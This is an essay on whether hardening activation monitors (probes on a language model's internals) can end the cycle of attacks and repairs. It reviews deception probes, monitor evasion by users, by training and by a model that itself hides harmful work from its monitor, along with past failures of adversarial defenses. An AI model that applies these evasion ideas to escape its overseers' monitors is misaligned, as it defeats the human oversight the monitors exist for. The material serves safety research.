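# Whether hardening can end the attack-defense cycle for activation monitors

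## What activation monitors are and how they are hardened

An activation monitor is a detector that reads a neural network's activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it runs. It checks them for signs of harmfulness, deception or some other property, whereas most safety filters examine the text that the user typed or the model wrote. This is useful because a model's output can look innocent when the processing behind it is not. The check also takes little extra computation, since the model has already produced the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already runs some of these monitors in its Gemini models.

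Monitors can be evaded, meaning that harmful behavior continues while the monitor's score stays below its alarm threshold. In the attack-defense cycle, researchers publish a monitor, someone finds a way to evade it, the researchers repair it, and someone finds a way to evade the repaired version. Hardening is any change to the monitor, or to the model it monitors, that makes evasion more difficult.

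### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines it with information from earlier tokens to compute a new list for the next layer. The model uses the last layer's list to predict the next token. The lists that the layers compute are called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly released model from Meta that many monitoring studies use, has 80 layers.

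Concepts tend to show up in such a list as a shift in many numbers at once, and a single number rarely means anything that a person could name. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to recognize one of these shifts. Its accuracy depends on which layer of the model it reads. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments and found that accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and declined slightly toward the end.

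The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a layer produced only three numbers per token, where real layers produce thousands. Take the activations (2, −1, 0.5), the weights (1, 0.5, 2) and a bias of −1.5:

score = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) − 1.5 = 1.0

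probability = 1/(1 + e^(−1.0)) ≈ 0.73

So this probe gives a probability of about 73% that the token belongs to, for example, a deceptive answer. To train the probe, a developer runs the model on examples labeled deceptive or honest and stores the activations. The developer then adjusts the probe's weights and bias, without changing the model, until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

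A linear probe can give different activations the same score. The activations (1, −1, 1) also score 1.0, although two of the three numbers differ from the earlier example. The score changes only when the activations move along the probe's direction, not when they move at right angles to it. That one direction may carry only a small part of the relevant information. Boxo and colleagues found about 20 separate linear directions that carry information about deception in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion.

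A real exchange has many tokens, so the developer also has to decide how to merge their scores into one. This choice can decide whether the monitor works at all. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of harmful cyber requests placed inside very long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely moves an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that weighted the tokens within short windows and kept the highest window's score missed 3%.

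### Thresholds and false alarms

To turn a probability into a decision, someone sets a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags.

If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so if each alarm blocked a user, the monitor would mostly interrupt innocent people. This is why developers care so much about performance at low false-positive rates. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

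Papers often report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to how one will perform in deployment. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which serious harm was possible. Their preferred probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that the probes could serve as a first filter, where a false alarm leads only to a second check by a slower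 monitor.

### Detecting strategic deception

Activation monitors seem most useful for detecting deception, because a model that lies well leaves little evidence in its text for a filter to catch. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on simple pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on short role-plays. They then tested the probes on situations in which Llama-3.3-70B deceived for a purpose, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

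The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. The paper still calls current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception," partly because the probe sometimes fires when deception is only the topic. The 1% false-alarm rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception, so the rate could well be higher in conversations about fraud or espionage.

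Later results are mixed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites a finding that probes of this type do poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also discusses the worry that a model trained to tell a particular lie may not hold the belief it supposedly lies about, which would leave the test with no lie to detect. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 labeled transcripts for *Telling FIBS* and trained larger probes on them. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on agents that pursued a hidden side task while doing honest work, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' visible actions. They too name false positives as a possible obstacle in real deployments.

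These results are good, but they settle little about the attack-defense cycle. The agents in *Telling FIBS* had a side task to finish, and none in the main results tried to keep the probe's score low. High accuracy against agents that ignore the monitor doesn't establish high accuracy against agents that try to evade it.

### Three sources of pressure

Any search or training process that rewards a low monitor score puts the monitor under optimization pressure. The pressure can come from a user, the model's training, or the model itself. Much of the disagreement about hardening comes from treating these cases as the same, though each has its own threat model (what the adversary knows, what it can change, and what resources it has) and its own order in which attacker and defender act.

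A user can change only the input. The dangerous case is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding version in which the attacker knows the base model and the whole monitoring procedure except for one secret key, has unlimited computing power, and can query the deployed model without limit, but never sees the monitor's verdict. If the monitor is public and has no secret part, this attacker can run an exact copy of it, and any input that evades the copy will also evade the original. The attacker starts searching after the developer has committed to a monitor. The developer can respond only after noticing a failure, and a successful evasion triggers no alarm.

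Training puts pressure on a monitor when the developer adds the monitor's score to the training objective. The aim is usually to improve the model's behavior, since penalizing high scores from a probe that detects harmful answers should make the answers less harmful. Training can lower the penalty by making the model behave better, but it can also shift the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects the same bad behavior. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this shift circumvention but avoid attributing intent to it, since training only adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, argues that where training can satisfy the objective by improving behavior, the probe only has to be harder to fool than the behavior is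 to improve, which is much easier to achieve than a probe that is impossible to fool.

In this case the developer acts last, because the weights stay fixed after training and the developer can then fit a new probe to the finished model. The new probe could still detect the property in most of the settings that Fel and colleagues tried, and in the experiments of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

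The remaining possibility is a model that itself aims to avoid detection. Such a model would have to suspect that a monitor exists and carry out the harmful part of its work in a way that keeps the monitor's score low. It acts after the developer has set the monitor, so it moves last within any one exchange. But it gets no feedback unless someone shows it the score, and it can't test a thousand variants in private as a user with a copy of the monitor can. A developer who stores the activations can also check them again later with a better probe, though too late to prevent the damage.

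### Kinds of hardening

Most proposals fall into one of six kinds, and developers often use several together.

- Retraining on evasions means collecting the cases that got through, labeling them and training the monitor again. Probes learn from little data: McKenzie and colleagues improved theirs noticeably with 32 examples from a new setting, although these were ordinary examples and not evasions.
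- Combining monitors helps when they make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, an early case for probes as safeguards, reported that their errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that a probe and a text classifier together let through fewer attacks than two text classifiers did.
- Reading more layers gives the monitor more of the computation to work with; Cunningham and colleagues got their lowest rate of missed attacks, about 1.4%, from a probe on all layers, and did worse each time they used fewer.
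- Non-linear probes can pick up patterns that no single weighted sum captures. On one large model, Kimi K3, the more complex designs of Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.98 where a set of linear probes reached 0.89, but on the other larger models the gap was at most 0.05.
- Secret components deny the attacker an exact copy. Aremu and colleagues fine-tune the model so that its activations line up with a secret random direction whenever it produces harmful content, and monitor that direction; at a 1% false-positive rate this cut evasion by more than half, compared with monitors that attackers evaded at least 79% of the time.
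- Training the model so that its activations stay readable works on the model instead of the monitor. One way is to let the probe's score influence which answers training rewards while blocking any direct adjustment of the activations to suit the probe, a setting in which Fel and colleagues found the original probe still largely reliable.

The evidence for these methods is uneven. The gains from more layers and from combining monitors come from tests on fixed collections of attacks, which show how a monitor handles known attacks but little about how it would handle someone who has studied the improved version. Kramár and colleagues built better probes that coped with long prompts, but they write that their techniques do not significantly lower the success rate of adaptive attacks. The secret key is the only one of these methods designed from the start against an adaptive attacker, but a good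 share of the attacks still got through.

### The question and the two positions

People disagree about whether hardening can end the cycle, leaving no workable evasion within a stated threat model, or can only make the next evasion harder. Those who expect the cycle to continue point to the record of machine-learning defenses. Cunningham and colleagues, who build such defenses, grant that none is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically find new attacks on defenses that used to work. A commenter on Nanda's post raises a further worry about training against a model's internals. If bad behavior disappears from the monitor after such training, it may only have moved to where the monitor can't detect it, and no detector kept out of training remains to check. Those who think the cycle can end argue that a model has to compute a harmful plan to carry it out, so the plan must be represented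 somewhere in the activations, and a developer who holds the weights and can keep refitting monitors should be able to find it. Both sides could agree that the plan is represented there and still disagree about whether monitors can detect it in time and without too many false alarms.

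## The case against: what happened to earlier defenses

The pessimistic argument is an induction from earlier defenses. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed many ways to stop people from fooling neural networks, and nearly all of them failed once someone who knew how they worked tested them. Activation monitors are also classifiers trained on examples, and they also face an adversary who chooses the input. So hardened monitors will probably fail too, including those that nobody has evaded yet.

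In three re-evaluations between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested 32 published defenses and got past 30 of them. The two that held both relied on adversarial training, which means training a network on attacks against itself. The researchers don't seem to have picked easy targets. One study took the first seven papers released on its subject, another took every defense of a certain type at one conference, and the last chose for variety among peer-reviewed papers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few of the field's attempts to withstand adaptive attacks had succeeded, and that other researchers had quickly shown most papers proposing defenses to be wrong.

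One reason to expect this pattern is that an attacker only has to find one way around a defense, while the defender has to show that there is none, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers mostly study these on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is a radius of 8/255, which means that each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

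### Ten detectors

By 2017, several groups were trying only to detect altered images rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors and bypassed all of them. Three of the ten used activations from the network's hidden layers, so they were in effect early activation monitors.

Metzen and colleagues had built one of the three, a small neural network attached to the inner layers of an image classifier. It caught 99% of images altered by simple, fast methods. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger method that used no knowledge of the detector. The best detector they could train caught 81% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary ones. An attacker who knew the detector's parameters defeated it completely, with changes still invisible. Keeping the parameters secret helped little,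 since images that fooled one copy of the detector also fooled a copy trained on different data 84% of the time, and 98% when the attacker made somewhat larger changes.

Li and Li's detector was even closer to the probes that developers use now. They trained a linear classifier on a compressed version of each layer's activations and rejected an image if any classifier flagged it. On large photographs, the first classifier in the chain caught 80% of altered images with no false alarms. In the re-evaluation on CIFAR-10, it caught 56% of altered images and flagged 40% of ordinary ones. The full chain flagged 98% of ordinary images, which made it unusable. The two tests used different images and different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

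Feinman and colleagues compared each image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of ordinary images from the same class, expecting altered images to look unusual there. On CIFAR-10, the altered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. The method worked on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew could evade it, but only with changes large enough for people to start noticing.

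One detector that worked on raw pixels separated altered MNIST digits from ordinary ones very well, but Carlini and Wagner found that it relied on a quirk of the dataset. Nearly all MNIST images have an empty border, and the usual attacks left faint marks in it. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector found no difference between altered and ordinary images. A probe can fail in a similar way. For example, the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fire on text that discusses deception but isn't deceptive.

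The detector that did best ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the images altered by the first adaptive attack, but a better-designed attack got through 98% of the time. If the testers had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a robust detector. The defense still forced changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though these were too small to see. It was the only one of the ten defenses that the testers didn't consider completely broken.

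The original results differ from these mostly because the original tests were weak. Designers had tried their detectors on simple attacks by someone who didn't know the detector existed, often using only images of handwritten digits. Some had reported overall accuracy without separating missed attacks from false alarms. Carlini and Wagner asked for recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which several recent papers on probes report. Carlini and Wagner also asked designers to show that an attacker who knows the defense can't evade it, which is much less common.

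### Better tests, same result

A year later, many designers were testing against stronger attacks, and some defenses appeared to survive them. At ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, nine papers claimed, based on experiments rather than proofs, that their defenses could resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine and found the same flaw in seven.

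To find an adversarial example, an attacker usually follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error fastest. A defense can spoil this calculation, for example by rounding the pixel values or adding randomness. The search then fails, although images that fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients, and after correcting for it they got past six of the seven defenses completely and the other one partially. For one randomized defense, the designers had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, but accuracy fell to zero in the re-evaluation.

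The designers had taken a failed search for adversarial examples as evidence that none existed. Two simple checks can expose this mistake. An attacker who may change the whole image without limit should always succeed, so if the attack fails under those conditions, the attack is at fault. It is also at fault if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the guided search misses.

By 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen of these defenses and brought all of them well below their published results. The designers of twelve confirmed the findings. The attacks required only more careful use of known techniques.

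This time the errors were harder to spot. Some designers had reused an attack that worked on an older defense without adapting it to theirs. Others had given the attack a goal that didn't match what it takes to fool the defense, so even a perfect search would have failed. Some had stopped the search too early. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automatic tool can catch all these errors, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, the leading automated test suite, only partly broke two of the defenses that they broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to detectors.

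Of the thirteen defenses, the most relevant to hardened monitors is a set of detectors that Yin and colleagues had trained against attacks on the detectors themselves. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to resist their attacks because its designers seemed to have done everything right. At a 5% false-positive rate, the attacks reduced the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11%, and of a version that used only the detectors from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce it much further.

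The table compares six defenses on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues re-tested PixelDefend, thermometer encoding and plain adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the other three.

| Defense | Robust accuracy in the original tests | Robust accuracy in the re-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model first) | 46% | 9% |
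| Thermometer encoding (codes pixel values in steps), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest activations in each layer), with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net (masks and reconstructs the image), with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, used alone | 55% | 37% |
| Plain adversarial training | 45.8% | 47% |

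Plain adversarial training is the only defense that kept its original figure. Three of the others include adversarial training but did worse than adversarial training alone. Their extra parts probably interfered with the attack that the designers used during training, so it missed the most damaging changes and the network never learned to resist them. Retraining a monitor on known evasions could fail in the same way if the collection leaves out the hard ones.

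### Why adversarial training lasted

The plain version in the table comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem, in which one side tries to make a number small and the other tries to make it large:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from the set S of allowed changes. On CIFAR-10, S contains every change that moves no color value by more than 8. In the inner max, the attacker looks for the most damaging change. E averages the resulting loss over all images. In the outer min, the developer looks for weights that keep this average low.

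Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on an untouched image and 2.5 under the worst allowed change, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training would favor the first network because it counts only the loss on the untouched image. Adversarial training counts the loss under the worst allowed change, so it would favor the second.

The developer alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training images, the developer runs a short gradient search for damaging changes (seven steps on CIFAR-10), then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Each new batch gets a new attack on the updated network. A network trained on a stored collection of old attacks, by contrast, can learn to handle them without becoming robust in general. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a cruder one-step attack, the network similarly overfitted to it and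 had no resistance to the stronger search.

The method only works if the search comes close to the worst case. To check this, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a gradient search rarely misses a much more damaging change, and they accept that isolated exceptions may exist. They also stated exactly which changes the network should resist and invited others to attack it. Athalye and colleagues attacked it, found no sign of obfuscated gradients and could not refute the claim.

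The claim was modest, however. The network classified fewer than half of the attacked images correctly. Its accuracy on untouched images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. The training protects only against changes in the chosen set S, so a network trained against small changes to every pixel may do poorly against other kinds of changes.

### How far robust accuracy has risen

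Since then, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly, mostly through larger networks and more training images. It went from 45.8% in 2017 to 70.69% and then 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The later figures come from AutoAttack, which is somewhat harsher than the 2017 test, so they probably understate the real gain a little.

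This is real progress on a benchmark that many people were trying to break, but the network still fails on about a quarter of the images. An attacker who can choose among many images will have little trouble finding one that works, though an attacker who needs one particular image to work will often fail.

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how much further the method could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted formulas to the results. With training images of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

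L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is now the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the data. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E stays, however large both become. Converted to accuracy, the formula levels off at about 90%.

To see where the remaining 10% comes from, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. They couldn't reliably recognize 727 of them. In some, the object was no longer visible, and in others the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. If the people had recognized every image the network got right, their accuracy would average 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. So part of the ceiling comes from the benchmark,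 which penalizes a network for not recognizing objects that the altered images no longer show. Without those 727 images, the network scores 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. These figures are rough because the panel included only three people, all from the team that built the network.

The gap between 79% and 96% is still wide, and larger networks alone won't close it. Reaching human performance on the original benchmark would take an estimated 10^30 computing operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors available in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement will have to come from more efficient training methods and better network designs. Their formula describes one family of networks under one training method, so it doesn't rule out such improvements.

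### Repeated repair in Go

In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. Images could be considered a bad test case, because a picture has so many pixels to tamper with and because networks see less well than people do anyway. Neither problem applies to Go, where an opponent can only make legal moves and the programs play far better than any human. The adversary is a weak player in general. It wins because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed ring, which amateurs easily learn to handle.

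Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three ways of fixing this. KataGo's developer had begun using one of them in December 2022, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that show the weakness. The hardened program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training that adversary against the hardened program, its win rate rose back to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defense. Another adversary, which had started from an earlier stage of training, exploited a quite different mistake and won 91% of its games. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new adversaries to the training. The version from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games to another variant of the ring attack, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than the roughly 64 it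 needs to play at a superhuman level.

The next defense automated the cycle and ran it for nine rounds. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat the program. The program usually ended up winning more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the program, beat the final program in 90% of games. Its win rate fell to 42% when the program searched as deeply as in the previous test. A more worrying result came from a fresh adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions. It was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, yet it won 81% of its games at a moderate search depth, and it also used a ring.

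The researchers also rebuilt the program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the different type of neural network that KataGo uses. Ring attacks beat this version too. The researchers suspect the cause is how these programs train, since a program that only plays against itself may never meet positions that expose a mistake both sides share.

The repairs made the program harder to beat. At equal search depth, the best ring attack won 97% of games against the 2022 program and 65% against the December 2023 version. But each repair mostly taught the program to handle the variants it had practiced on. A human player who understands one variant understands them all, because to a human they are nearly the same. The adversaries trained without access to the program's weights. They could only run a fixed version of it, on any position and as often as they liked.

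### How far the induction reaches

The pattern has since appeared in language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had bypassed twelve recent defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

These earlier defenses were all empirical, meaning the evidence for their safety was that the attacks people tried didn't work. Their failures provide little evidence about certified robustness, which rests on a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues deliberately left out two papers that offered such proofs. But almost every hardened activation monitor so far is an empirical defense, so this exception doesn't help them much at present.

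If the main evidence for a new monitor is its designers' own tests, the record of earlier defenses gives good grounds to expect that a capable attacker who knows the monitor will probably do much better than those tests suggest. Designers' methods improved between 2017 and 2020 without changing the outcome, which makes this forecast more convincing. A new monitor therefore deserves some distrust until people with no stake in it have tried hard to evade it.

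The record of earlier defenses is much weaker as an argument that hardening is pointless. Re-testing showed that published figures were too high, but some of the defenses kept a good part of their effect. Adversarial training kept nearly all of its effect, and later versions have added almost 28 percentage points. Nobody has derived a general limit from the failures. The ceiling of about 90% comes from one benchmark and is partly due to a flaw in how that benchmark defines success.

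Nearly all the attackers in these studies could also examine the defense in full, or at least query a fixed copy without limit, before committing to an attack. Their successes are therefore the strongest evidence about a user who has a copy of a public monitor, and weaker evidence about a model that gets no feedback on its score or a probe that the developer fits after training. An optimist can reasonably argue from these differences, but pointing out that monitors read a network's internal activations isn't enough, because three of the detectors that failed in 2017 did that too.

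## Whether the record on image classifiers carries over to activation monitors

The repeated failure of image detectors is stronger evidence because there is a theoretical reason for it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that is robust to image changes of a given size can, in principle, be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes half that size. Years of work on robust classifiers had produced only modest results, so researchers had reason to doubt any claim of a very robust detector. But the proof relies on conditions that attacks on activation monitors mostly don't meet, and this is where the comparison between image detectors and monitors fails.

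### The theorem

Many people had assumed that detecting an altered image was easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector can reject the image without working out what it originally showed.

Tramèr compares a classifier f, which must give every input a label, with a detector g, which may also reject an input (written ⊥). An ordinary input x has the correct label y, and the attacker may replace x with any x̂ at a distance of at most ε. The two networks then have different standards to meet:

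robust risk of f at ε = the share of inputs x for which f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ within ε of x

robust risk of g at ε, with rejection = the share of inputs x for which g(x) ≠ y, or g(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ within ε of x

The classifier has to give the right label everywhere within ε, while the detector has to label the original correctly but may reject any altered version. Requiring a correct label on the original rules out a detector that rejects everything.

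The theorem starts from a detector with robust risk β at distance ε. From it, one can build a classifier whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β and which makes no more errors on ordinary inputs. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.
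3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take an input x on which the detector is robust at ε, and let the attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search might find some other accepted input x′ first. But a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), so

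d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

This puts x′ within ε of x, where every label the detector gives is correct. The classifier therefore succeeds on every input where the detector was robust.

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with ordinary inputs of class A at 0 and those of class B at 10. The detector labels points from −1 to 1 as A and points from 9 to 11 as B, and it rejects the rest. An attacker who can move an input by up to 8 can take 0 only as far as 8, and 10 only as far as 2, so neither reaches the points accepted as the other class. The detector is therefore robust at ε = 8, and the classifier built from it should be robust at ε = 4.

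Suppose the attacker moves an input from 0 to 4. The detector rejects 4, so the classifier searches every point within 4 of it, from 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range lie between 0 and 1, and all of them are labeled A, so the classifier correctly returns A. If the attacker could move the input to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and could return either label.

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever some point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker could move x to x̂, up to ε away, and the detector accepted x̂ with a wrong label, then the classifier would give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust on x. On the line, a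 classifier with its boundary at 5 is robust at 4, and the detector built from it rejects roughly everything between 1 and 9, as the original detector did.

This direction has a greater drawback, because the new detector also rejects ordinary inputs that lie too close to a boundary. It also requires a midpoint between two inputs. Two images always have one, but two sentences that differ by a single word have no sentence halfway between them.

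Together, the two results mean that a classifier allowed to reject inputs can be robust at twice the distance of one that must label every input. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

### Checking fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to test whether published claims were plausible. If a detector has 75% robust accuracy at some distance, the theorem implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, which can be compared with the best classifiers in the literature. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined, the implied classifier was far better than the best one then known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough.

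Most papers didn't report robust risk directly, so he calculated an upper bound by adding the error rates. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of ordinary images, missed at most 19% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 20% of ordinary images. In the worst case these errors never overlap and total 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. The best classifier reached 10% robust accuracy against perturbations half as large.

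The table shows this claim with four others on CIFAR-10, from Yin, Feinman, Miller, Roth and their colleagues. The distances differ between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Detector | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier then known, at ε/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yin and colleagues | at least 90% | 66% |
| Miller and colleagues | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | at least 56% | 10% |
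| Feinman and colleagues | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | at least 66% | 79% |

Like the earlier failures, these happened mainly because most of the designers had not tried adaptive attacks. Raghuram and colleagues had, but on handwritten digits they claimed robustness to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can turn a 3 into a real 8, which no detector could be expected to catch.

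Roth and colleagues' detector is one of the two that the check did not flag. This doesn't show that the detector works, since the check catches only claims that are too good to be plausible. Results with mathematical proofs fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

One could object that the implied classifier is far too slow to use, so its existence would be no breakthrough. The construction takes a trained detector and changes only what happens when an input arrives, so it needs no new training examples. It therefore preserves sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given error rate, but not computing time. Step 2 searches for an accepted input near each rejected one, and for a deep network no efficient method is sure to find such an input.

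Tramèr replies that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images they trained on, but they do worse on new images. Nobody knew how to make up for a lack of data with more computation, so a slow but very robust classifier would still have been a surprise. He grants that this is an unproven judgment about the evidence. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt claims about a detector's robustness, but it can't disprove them.

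### Why the theorem doesn't reach monitors

An alarm from an activation monitor resembles a rejection. But the network behind the monitor writes text, and text has no single correct label.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection, where the defender flags inputs on which a published model goes wrong, with mitigation, where the defender may also replace the model's answer with a correct one. For classification the two are equivalent, without a limit on distance and without much more computing time. A mitigating defender can act as a detector by flagging every input on which its answer differs from the model's, because two correct labels must agree.

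Two good answers to a request for a business plan will almost never agree, so the same rule would flag nearly everything. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection. Detection and mitigation are therefore not equivalent in general for generated text, and detection can be the harder of the two. Pessimists can't use a general equivalence to explain their view, but the result gives no reason for confidence either. Because the task is artificial, it also doesn't show that detection is hopeless for real language models.

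### No small distance limits the attacker

Image researchers limit the attacker to small changes so that the correct label stays the same. If the attacker replaced a cat with a dog, the classifier would be right to answer "dog". *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmful output, by contrast, is something a model should never produce, whatever the prompt. So there is no natural reason to limit the attacker to small changes to a starting text, and a user may try role-play, another language or a conversation over many turns.

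A distance between prompts is easy to define, for example by counting changed words, but a useful radius is hard to find because adding "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can keep its meaning. Even some image attacks cause this problem. Tramèr mentions adversarial patches, which alter one connected area of a picture by any amount. Their size violates the triangle inequality, because two patches in opposite corners can each be tiny, but a single patch that covers both has to span almost the whole image.

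This favors the pessimist, because adversarial training depends on a stated set of allowed changes. Without one, developers mostly train on attacks they already know, and a proof of robustness has no definite set of changes to cover. The CIFAR-10 figures also can't serve as a forecast for monitors, since they all assume a fixed radius.

### The harmful behavior has to survive

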